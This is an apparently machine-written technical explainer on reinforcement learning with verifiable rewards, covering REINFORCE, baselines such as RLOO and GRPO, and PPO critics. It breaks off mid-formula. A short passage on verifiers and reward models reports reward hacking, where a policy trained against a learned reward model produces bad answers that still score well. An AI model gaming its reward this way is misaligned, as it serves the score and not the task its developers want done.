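# Reinforcement learning from verifiable outcomes without a learned value function

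## What is outcome-supervised reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a complete answer, the program scores the final result, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. "Outcome-supervised" means that the score depends only on the final result, not the steps leading to it. Developers use RLVR mostly for reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out many steps before giving an answer.

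In earlier stages of training, the model trains on existing text, and each update raises the probability of the next token in that text (a token is a word or a piece of one). In RLVR, the model writes the text itself and receives only one number per answer from outside. That is very little to learn from, so recipes use a large number of answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 updates on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million graded answers. Over that run, the model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

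### The training loop

One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a collection of problems that come with reference answers or tests.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model. Sampling is random, so the answers differ.
3. Run the checking program, the verifier, on each finished answer and record its score.
4. Compare each score with a baseline, which is roughly the score one would have expected on that prompt. The difference is the advantage.
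5. Change the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

The updated model then writes new answers, and the round repeats. Each R1-Zero update used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, and each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in the run). In practice, one round of sampling can supply several updates. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had already been updated 15 times before it trained on the last batch. Researchers call answers from an earlier version of the model off-policy data.

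The loop pushes up the average score, J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], where θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the model and R is the score. Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities drift away from those of a frozen earlier copy. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many reasoning recipes have since stopped using it.

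The five steps don't strictly require a second neural network, but step 4 can use one. Training a network to predict the expected score is one of several ways to work out that score in step 4.

### Verifiers and reward models

For mathematics, the verifier is an answer matcher. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a fixed place, often inside a typeset box. The verifier extracts the answer, standardizes its notation and compares it with the reference answer, scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Comparing raw strings would reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, so better matchers parse both as mathematics and test whether they are equal. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives Math-Verify as an example of a ready-made matcher. Simpler rules can also work. For grade-school word problems, the Allen Institute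 for AI's *Tulu 3* (2024) compared the last number in each response with the reference answer.

The verifier for code runs the program against a set of tests. If the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, a unit test might call it with 10 and check that it returns 55. The answer earns its reward if it passes every test. DeepSeek hid its tests for competition problems from the model and made them check speed as well as correctness. For some of these problems the official tests were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, used known correct solutions to throw out invalid tests, and then kept the tests that known wrong solutions failed.

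*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds factual questions (checked against a database) and games (checked by who won) to the list of checkable domains. *Tulu 3* also covered instructions containing constraints that can be checked mechanically, using a small function for each type of constraint. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically, though software can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean.

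In practice, the reward is rarely just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek added a reward for putting the reasoning between the proper tags. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer and subtracted 10 from any answer that hit the length limit before it ended.

The older alternative to a verifier is a reward model, a neural network that learns to score answers from people's preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training fits the network so that P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores it gives the two answers and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of 2 points, for example, should mean that annotators prefer the first answer about 88% of the time. Unlike an answer matcher, a reward model can score anything, including an essay or an apology. But its score is only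 a guess about what people would like, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to produce bad answers that score well, a problem called reward hacking.

DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. R1 used them for general helpfulness, with another model's judgements replacing those of annotators, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked the same problem. *Tulu 3* found that on word problems, using the verifier's score alone worked better than adding a reward model's score to it. Matchers and tests also make mistakes, but people can read and fix the rules that cause them.

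### Four answers to one problem

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from an example. The prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", the reference answer is 408, and the model writes four answers.

| Answer | Working | Final result | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 1 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, 340 + 58 = 398 | 398 | 0 |
| C | 17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 24 = 401 | 401 | 0 |
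| D | 10 × 24 = 240, 7 × 24 = 148, 240 + 148 = 388 | 388 | 0 |

The **policy** is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the **prefix**, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A **trajectory**, or rollout, is one complete answer of T tokens. For a model that uses tools, a trajectory is a whole episode, including the tool calls. The **outcome reward** R is the single number in the last column.

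If this policy solves this prompt with probability p = 0.25, the four rewards happen to average exactly p, but four samples are too few to estimate p reliably. About 32% of groups of four would contain no correct answer.

The **value function** V extends p to unfinished answers. V(prefix) is the expected outcome reward if the current policy continues from that prefix. Before the first token, it equals p. Answers A and B share the prefix "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 =". Suppose each number is one token, and the policy continues with "68" two-thirds of the time and "58" otherwise. Suppose also that it succeeds 90% of the time after "68" and never after "58". The value at the shared prefix is then 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. It rises to 0.9 after "68" and drops to 0 after "58".

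These values are unknown in a real run, so developers train a neural network called a **critic** to approximate them. The critic is usually a copy of a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a critic predicts the future reward from a partial answer and keeps training alongside the policy, whereas a reward model scores complete answers and stays frozen during the reinforcement learning.

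A **baseline** is an amount subtracted from the reward to make the update less noisy, and the **advantage** is what remains. The simplest baseline here is the average of the four rewards, 0.25. Answer A then has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. So answer A raises the probability of the opening "17 × 20 = 340" and answer B lowers it, though the text is the same and correct in both. With a perfect critic, the advantage could differ from token to token. For a token before the last, it would be the value after the token minus the value before it, which is +0.3 for "68" and −0.6 for "58". Working out which tokens deserve credit or blame is called **credit assignment**.

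### One action per token, or one per answer

Reinforcement learning describes its problems in terms of states, actions and rewards, and there are two ways to fit text generation into that scheme.

In the token-level view, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. The reward is R for the last token and zero for every other token. There is normally no discounting, which would make later rewards count for less. Lambert points out that the score applies to the whole text, so there is no principled reason to shrink the early tokens' share. In the whole-answer view, the state is the prompt, the complete answer is a single action, and R is its reward. Researchers call this the bandit view, after the slot machine, which gives one payout per pull.

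These are two descriptions of the same process. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Here π is the policy. Making the whole answer more probable therefore means making its tokens more probable. If every token has the same advantage, the basic update is the same under either view. The choice starts to matter once different tokens get different weights.

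Researchers disagree about whether it is useful to assign credit to individual parts of an answer. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that modelling partial answers adds unnecessary complexity, at least when training on human preferences, because only full answers earn a true reward. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the intuition that credit for individual steps matters. It measured how each step in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems changed the chance of success, and found that most steps barely changed it. If a few steps decide the result, a method that weights all tokens equally spends most of its update on tokens that made little difference.

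In the token-level view, appending a token is deterministic, because the same prefix plus the same token always gives the same new prefix. All the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. Training can therefore restart from any point in any answer by feeding the prefix back in. This is close to impossible with a robot, since nobody can put the room back exactly as it was halfway through a task. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning software only allows a reset to the beginning.

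In the example, one could sample a hundred continuations of the prefix that ends in "17 × 4 =" and count how many reach 408. The fraction that do would be an unbiased estimate of the value at that prefix, obtained without a critic, but the model would have to generate a hundred extra continuations. This method is less dependable for agents that act on the world outside the text, because feeding the transcript back in does not restore a file that the agent deleted.

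### From REINFORCE to R1

Ronald Williams published the basic update rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and his version already included a baseline. In 2017, John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic and limits how far one batch of data can move the policy.

PPO came to language models through preference training. OpenAI researchers applied it to text continuation in 2019 and to summarization in 2020, and their InstructGPT work of 2022 made it the standard template for assistants. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO can need four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic. A verifier replaces the reward model, but PPO still needs the critic. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the name RLVR in November 2024, still used PPO with a critic.

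OpenAI had shown its reasoning model o1 two months earlier and said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length, but did not publish the algorithm. DeepSeek published the algorithm for its own model, R1, in January 2025. R1 used a verifier for its reasoning tasks and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek's earlier mathematics work. GRPO drops the critic and compares the answers within a group, much as the baseline of 0.25 does above. By June 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that critic-free methods dominated practice, while a few researchers still argued that critics help on long tasks.

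## How does REINFORCE learn from a single score at the end of an answer?

A verifier gives the answer 408 a score of 1 and the answer 398 a score of 0, and changing the model's weights doesn't change either score. The weights only affect the probability that the model writes each answer. So the gradient, which is the direction in which to move the weights, has to come from these probabilities. REINFORCE estimates it from sampled answers and their scores.

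### Deriving the update

Take one prompt x and rewards of 0 or 1. The average score is then the success probability p, which is a sum over every answer the model could write:

p = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y)

Write ∇ for the vector of derivatives with respect to the weights. R(y) does not depend on the weights, so

∇p = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. Sampling doesn't help yet either. A sample average estimates a sum in which each term is multiplied by its probability, and here that factor is missing. The derivative of a logarithm puts it back. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, we have ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

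∇p = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling an answer, running the verifier, and multiplying the reward by the vector S = ∇log π(y | x). S points in the direction that raises the log-probability of that answer fastest. Since an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, S is a sum of one vector per token.

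The same derivation works for agents that use tools. The probability of an episode then also includes factors for what the tools return, but Shen and colleagues show that these factors do not depend on the weights, so their gradients are zero. They also describe a standard refinement, which multiplies each token's vector only by the rewards that come after that token, since a token cannot affect earlier rewards. When the only reward comes at the end, this refinement changes nothing, and every token's vector is still multiplied by the full R.

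Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that REINFORCE is close to ordinary supervised training. With rewards of 0 and 1, the update is the same as in supervised training on a text, except that the model wrote the text and only correct answers count. In the example from the previous section, the update would make answer A (408) more likely. The three wrong answers would contribute nothing to the update and would become less likely only because A becomes more likely.

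### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Now replace R with R − b, where b is some number fixed before the model samples its answer. The expected update changes by −E[b S], and that term is zero:

E[b S] = b Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b ∇(Σ_y π(y | x)) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. REINFORCE therefore stays unbiased for any b of this kind, meaning that its average estimate equals the true gradient.

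The proof pulls b out of the sum, so b must not depend on the answer being scored, but it may depend on almost anything else. Applied token by token, the argument also allows b to depend on the prefix, which is why a critic can serve as a baseline. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) states that any extra information used in the baseline should be independent of the current token, given the prefix. The baseline can therefore use the reference answer, or other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, but not the answer's own reward or later tokens. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) predicts the baseline from the model's internal activations while it answers. Using an answer's own activations would break the rule, so the method samples two answers per prompt and uses the activations from each to predict the baseline for the other.

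In the extreme case where b is the answer's own reward, R − b is always zero and the model learns nothing.

### Why a good baseline reduces noise

Suppose the verifier gave 101 points for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one. By the proof above, the expected gradient would be the same as with scores of 1 and 0. But every sampled answer, right or wrong, would now have a large effect on the weights, and random variation in which answers the model sampled would obscure the useful one-point difference. Subtracting 100 from each score removes this problem.

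The same thing happens on a smaller scale with rewards of 0 and 1. The variance of the estimate is E[(R − b)² ‖S‖²] − ‖∇p‖², where ‖S‖ is the length of S. The second term does not depend on b. If right and wrong answers have roughly equal ‖S‖², what matters is the average squared advantage:

E[(R − b)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − b)²

The average squared advantage is smallest when the baseline b equals p, the model's chance of solving the prompt. On a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, moving from b = 0 to b = 0.9 cuts the average squared advantage from 0.9 to 0.09. On a prompt that it solves 10% of the time, moving from b = 0 to b = 0.1 cuts it only from 0.10 to 0.09. So a baseline for rewards of 0 and 1 mostly helps on easy prompts, where almost every sampled answer would otherwise lead to an update that makes that answer more likely.

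Longer answers make the noise worse because S is a sum over all tokens, and its variance grows with the number of tokens. The same final reward multiplies every term in that sum.

### The baseline with the least variance

Right and wrong answers need not have equal ‖S‖², and then b = p isn't optimal. Setting the derivative of E[(R − b)² ‖S‖²] with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[R ‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²]

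The optimal baseline is the average reward with each answer weighted by its squared gradient length, a result from the 1990s and early 2000s. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) calls the unweighted expected reward optimal. Choi and colleagues more accurately call it near-optimal.

The gap can be large in small models. For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and two possible answers, and gives the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). S is then 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one, and the formula gives b* = 1 − p. At p = 0.9, the best baseline is 0.1. Using 0.9 instead gives 64 times the variance of using no baseline, because the rare wrong answer has a much longer gradient. Gradient lengths differ much less between right and wrong answers when a language model writes thousands of tokens, since any particular answer is improbable whether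 it is right or wrong.

How much this matters for language models is an empirical question. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, presented at the ICML conference, measured squared gradient lengths for answers to the same prompt and found that they differ considerably. They also found that the ranking changes along the way: an answer with a small accumulated total at token 100 can have a large one at token 600. So they use a separate baseline for each position t:

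B_t = E[R W_t] / E[W_t]

W_t is the sum of the squared gradient lengths of the tokens up to t. (The paper has the reward still to come in place of R, which is the same thing when the only reward is at the end.) Computing these lengths exactly would take a separate backward pass for every token. Li and colleagues approximate each one from the model's output probabilities:

w = 1 − 2π(chosen token) + Σ_v π(v)²

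where v runs over all possible tokens. In the multiplication example, the model wrote "68" with probability 2/3 and "58" with probability 1/3. The formula gives about 0.22 for "68" and 0.89 for "58". A token that the model was nearly sure of gets almost zero. The baseline at a given position is therefore closest to the rewards of the answers that have so far taken the most unlikely tokens.

The baseline is "optimal" only under several approximations. The derivation assumes that gradients at different positions in an answer mostly point the same way, and that all answers to a prompt have about the same amount of squared gradient remaining. Even then, the result is a mixture of the weighted average and the plain average, and the method keeps only the weighted one. Li and colleagues show that the best baseline is the value function under different assumptions, namely that gradients at different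 positions are uncorrelated and that a gradient's length depends only on the prefix.

Li and colleagues still got good results when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. The peak score on the 2024 AIME was 37.3% with the token baseline, 33.1% with a single optimal baseline per answer, and 31.4% with GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, the corresponding peaks were 30.3%, 30.1%, and 25.3%. With the token baseline, 4 answers per prompt did about as well as 32 and used roughly two-thirds fewer tokens. GRPO's runs eventually collapsed, so part of the gap in peak scores may come from how long each run stayed stable.

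### Baselines without a critic

Most recipes use a simpler baseline. The one that takes the least computation is the running mean of all rewards so far. Past rewards cannot depend on the current answer, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. But the same baseline applies to every prompt, whether easy or hard. If the running mean is 0.5 and the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, the average squared advantage on that prompt is 0.25, nearly three times the minimum of 0.09.

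ReMax (Ziniu Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate baseline for each prompt. The model generates one extra answer by always picking the most probable token, and the reward of this "greedy" answer is the baseline. This keeps the gradient estimate unbiased because the greedy answer depends only on the prompt and the weights, not on the sampled answer. But with a 0/1 verifier, the baseline can only be 0 or 1. For a prompt with p = 0.5, either value gives an average squared advantage of 0.5, which is twice the minimum and the same as with no baseline.

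RLOO samples K answers and judges each against the mean reward of the others:

A_i = R_i − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

The model samples the answers independently, so the gradient estimate is also unbiased with the leave-one-out mean as the baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues describe this mean as a value function without parameters, which the method re-estimates at every step. The estimate is noisy. For 0/1 rewards, the average squared advantage is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), where p is the probability of a correct answer and K is the number of answers per prompt. That is double the minimum at K = 2 and 14% above it at K = 8. Larger groups make the baseline more accurate, but with a fixed number of answers per update, they also mean fewer prompts.

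The simplest group baseline is the mean of all K rewards, including the answer's own. That breaks the independence rule. The damage turns out to be trivial, as several papers note, including Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Write b_i for the RLOO baseline. The K rewards add up to R_i + (K − 1)b_i, so

R_i − mean = R_i − (R_i + (K − 1) b_i)/K = ((K − 1)/K) × (R_i − b_i)

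Every advantage is the RLOO advantage times the same constant. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the corresponding expected gradient, ((K − 1)/K) ∇p. This estimate is technically biased, but the bias has no practical importance because a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can't be absorbed into the learning rate.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also divides by a standard deviation, but computes it over the whole batch. The basic version needs only one answer per prompt. It subtracts the batch mean, so its baseline, like a running mean, ignores how hard each prompt is. For reasoning tasks, Hu and colleagues recommend a second version, which first subtracts the group mean and then normalises over the batch. Each answer still slightly affects the batch statistics, but the resulting bias is close to zero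 with a thousand or more answers. The divisor is the same for all prompts, so it acts like a change in the learning rate.

Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of the success probability for each prompt separately, which gives a prompt-specific baseline even when the model writes only one answer. The method stores two numbers, α and β, roughly a count of recent successes and a count of recent failures. The baseline is α/(α + β). After a new reward R, the update is

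α ← ρα + R, β ← ρβ + (1 − R)

where ρ is below 1 and makes old results fade. It is smaller, so that they fade faster, when the policy has changed a lot since it last saw the prompt. Suppose α = 2, β = 6 and ρ = 0.875, and the new answer is correct. Its advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and only afterwards does the estimate rise to 2.75/8, or about 0.34. The order matters. Using the estimate from before the update keeps the baseline independent of the current answer, and so unbiased. Xu and Ding then normalise over the batch as in REINFORCE++.

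On five mathematics competitions, Xu and Ding's method and GRPO had almost the same average accuracy, 56.0% and 55.7%. With a majority vote over 32 answers, the difference was larger, at 63.8% against 60.4%. The baseline may not explain the whole difference, since the method also chooses its prompts differently. The method also needs a starting estimate for every prompt, which Xu and Ding got by sampling eight answers to each. Choi and colleagues consider that too much computation for large collections of prompts.

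### The four answers again

The table shows all of these for the earlier example, where answer A earned 1 and B, C and D earned 0. It assumes the greedy answer is correct, rewards average 0.5 both in the batch and in past training, and the stored estimate for this prompt is 0.25. The batch standard deviation s is 0.5 for raw rewards and 0.4 for group-centred rewards.

| Method | Advantage of A | Advantage of B, C and D | Expected gradient for a prompt |
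|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1 | 0 | ∇p |
| Running mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | ∇p |
| ReMax | 0 | −1 | ∇p |
| RLOO | 1 | −1/3 | ∇p |
| Group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 | ((K − 1)/K) ∇p |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | about ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | −1 | about ∇p / s |
| REINFORCE++ with group mean | 1.88 | −0.63 | about ((K − 1)/K) ∇p / s |
| Per-prompt estimate, before batch normalisation | 0.75 | −0.25 | ∇p |

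For GRPO, the standard deviation of the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, and 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73.

With ReMax, only the mistakes directly affect the update, while with no baseline only the correct answer does. Both estimates still average to ∇p over many samples. These formulas describe the first update after sampling, when the policy is still the one that wrote the answers, and they leave out PPO's clipping and any KL penalty.

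### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Imagine a very large group, so that the group mean is p and the group's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). GRPO's expected update is then

E[((R − p)/√(p(1 − p))) S] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

The last step holds because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). So in this limit GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, rather than the average success probability. Davis and Recht derive this, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reaches the same result. It adds that if a recipe subtracts a KL penalty from the reward before normalising, the division rescales the penalty along with the reward, differently for each prompt, whereas a penalty applied after normalisation keeps its size.

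Davis and Recht show that other common rules also maximise some increasing function of p. Training only on the correct answers, and averaging over however many there are, comes close to maximising log p. Dividing by the variance in place of the standard deviation comes close to maximising the log-odds. The slope of each function is the weight that a small gain in p receives:

| Function of p | Rule | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 |
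|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Subtract the mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 arcsin √p | Also divide by the standard deviation | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| log p | Average over correct answers only | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| log(p/(1 − p)) | Divide by the variance | 21 | 4 | 21 |

GRPO therefore gives more than twice as much weight to a gain on a very hard or very easy prompt as to the same gain on a prompt the model answers correctly half the time. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues called this effect a question-level difficulty bias and removed the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO.

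The weight doesn't necessarily make extreme prompts dominate the update, because it multiplies ∇p, which is usually small when p is near 0 or 1. In the one-weight model from before, ∇p is p(1 − p), so the whole update is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to √(p(1 − p)) with it. Both are largest at p = 0.5. The update for a prompt with p = 0.05 is 19% as large as for one with p = 0.5 without the division, and 44% as large with it.

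Real groups are also small, which weakens the effect. In a group of K answers with only one correct, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of √(K − 1), the largest possible for a group of that size. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that the weight on a gain in p approaches √(K − 1) as p goes to 0, whereas under the large-group formula it grows without limit. For K = 8, the weight approaches about 2.6, compared with about 1.9 at p = 0.5.

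Bay and Yearick measured the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the total update that goes to extreme prompts (p below 0.1 or above 0.9) from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of 8, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. So the difficulty bias is fairly small at common group sizes.

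The cap of √(K − 1) holds whatever the rewards are, because the distances between the rewards and their mean shrink along with the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues warn that the advantages explode when all rewards in a group are similar, since the standard deviation approaches zero, but the cap rules this out. Dividing by the standard deviation can still magnify trivial differences between a reward model's continuous scores into full-sized advantages. This doesn't happen with a plain 0/1 verifier, because two rewards are either equal or a whole point apart. Hu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's advantage is biased, but their proof assumes normally distributed rewards. For 0/1 rewards, it is more informative to say, as Davis and Recht do, that GRPO gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a different objective.

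It is unclear whether that objective is worse. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p, but they don't think the choice matters much in principle. With only one prompt, every increasing function of p is highest when p is highest. With many prompts, a model flexible enough to solve all of them would also reach the same optimum under any of these functions. The weights matter before training reaches that optimum, and when progress on one prompt comes at the expense of another.

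Bay and Yearick's simulation gives some support for the division. After 150 steps, the prompts that started in the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. But each simulated prompt had a separate weight, so training on one prompt could neither help nor harm the others. Dividing by a number that never exceeds 0.5 also at least doubles every update, so GRPO may have done better only because it took larger steps. The same problem affects comparisons on real models. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 at group size 8, and by a factor of up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. An experiment that drops the division but keeps the same learning rate therefore changes the step size as well as the objective.

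Hu and colleagues compared batch-wide with group-wise division on a tool-use task in mathematics, subtracting the group mean in both cases. Accuracy averaged over five sets of competition problems was 24.1% with the batch-wide version and 22.6% with GRPO. They also trained on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the 2025 AIME, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. This second result is weak evidence about normal training because there were so few training problems and both test scores were close to zero.

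### Groups that teach nothing

If all K answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This applies to RLOO, GRPO and the group-mean version of REINFORCE++. In GRPO, the advantage would be zero divided by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation.

For a prompt with success probability p, the chance of this is

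p^K + (1 − p)^K

At p = 0.9 and K = 8, all the answers in a group get the same score about 43% of the time, nearly always because every answer is right. At p = 0.5, this happens less than 1% of the time.

These empty groups do not bias RLOO, because its average over all groups, including the empty ones, is still ∇p. But they can waste a lot of computing time. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, 44% of groups of 8 would be empty, as would 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of 8 from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the calculated 44%. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, the share of answers in empty groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. Some rise is expected, because as a model improves, there are more prompts that it solves every time. Later recipes discard empty groups and sample new ones.

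A baseline from outside the group avoids advantages of exactly zero when every answer in the group gets the same score. If the stored estimate is 0.9 and all eight answers are correct, each has an advantage of +0.1, while a wrong answer would have −0.9. The eight updates are small, but they still raise the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones the model could have written.

No baseline helps when p is practically zero. A running mean of 0.5 would give every failed answer an advantage of −0.5 and push the model away from it, but the sample would contain no correct answer to push the model towards. Davis and Recht conclude that the model must already succeed some of the time, or someone must supply correct answers, before any version of this method can make progress.

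## What does PPO's critic do, and why did it fail on long reasoning?

Most of the baselines in the previous section assign one number to a whole answer. PPO's critic predicts the value at every prefix, so training can in principle reinforce the good steps of an answer and discourage the bad ones. This requires a second large model. On long reasoning tasks, PPO with ordinary settings sometimes made models worse. Researchers compared critics' predictions with measured success rates and found that the predictions carried little information about individual steps.

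### What the critic learns

In the simplest version, training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction, V̂(prefix), and the final reward:

loss = average over all prefixes of (V̂(prefix) − R)²

Every prefix of an answer has the same target, R, even when the answer is correct but the model would usually have failed from that prefix. The critic can still learn the prefix's value, because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the targets over all continuations. In the multiplication example, 60% of the continuations of "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 =" supply a target of 1 and 40% a target of 0, so the best prediction is 0.6, which is the prefix's value. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general case in *TPPO* by showing that the derivative of the expected squared error is zero exactly where the prediction equals the expected reward.

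The proof is about averages over many continuations of the same prefix. In a real run, a prefix longer than a few dozen tokens almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar prefixes, each with a single 0 or 1 as its target. The true values also shift whenever the policy changes, so the critic has to keep relearning them.

### From predictions to advantages

Write s_t for the prefix before token t. The one-step temporal-difference error is the change in the critic's prediction when the model adds that token:

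δ_t = V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

Nothing is left to predict after the last token, so the actual reward R replaces the next prediction, giving δ_T = R − V̂(s_T). For tokens before the last, δ_t is the true advantage if the critic is exactly right. Errors in the critic's predictions can make up most of δ_t.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds up the current and later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token:

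A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t) δ_T

(The original formula also has a discount factor, which is 1 here.) At λ = 0, only the token's own change counts. At λ = 1, all changes count equally and the intermediate predictions cancel:

A_t = [V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)] + [V̂(s_{t+2}) − V̂(s_{t+1})] + … + [R − V̂(s_T)] = R − V̂(s_t)

So at λ = 1, PPO's advantage is the REINFORCE advantage with the critic's prediction as the baseline. By the argument in the previous section, a bad critic makes the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it. At smaller λ, the critic's predictions at later prefixes partly replace the actual reward, which is called bootstrapping. This reduces noise, because chance events thousands of tokens later hardly affect the current token's advantage. But those later predictions depend on the current token, so errors in them bias the gradient.

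The table shows an example answer with four steps that ends correctly and earns a reward of 1. It treats each step as one action and assumes a perfect critic. The true values before the four steps are 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. Step 2 contains the main idea, and step 4 is a calculation that the model gets wrong 20% of the time.

| Advantage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (exact one-step credit) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
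| λ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| λ = 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompt-level baseline of 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

One-step credit goes only to the two steps that changed the chance of success. The four amounts add up to 0.7, the difference between the reward and the starting value. A prompt-level baseline, such as the group mean in RLOO or GRPO, gives the full 0.7 to every step, including the two that left the chance of success unchanged.

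The contrast is sharper if the model makes a mistake in step 4 and the reward is 0. One-step credit is then 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.8, so the good idea in step 2 still gets a positive update and only the mistake gets a negative one. The prompt-level baseline gives every step −0.3. Even with a perfect critic, λ = 1 gives −0.3 to the first two steps and −0.8 to the last two. Both methods therefore discourage the good idea in this answer.

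These errors average out to zero. After step 2, the model succeeds 80% of the time, so at λ = 1 that step's average advantage is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.5, which is the exact credit. But a training run may see a given step only once, so the errors for that step may not average out.

### Clipping is a separate part of PPO

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes clipping, PPO's limit on policy changes, as the algorithm's main contribution and GAE as a separate choice of how to estimate advantages.

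Clipping is useful when a run makes several updates on the same batch of answers. Let ρ be the importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

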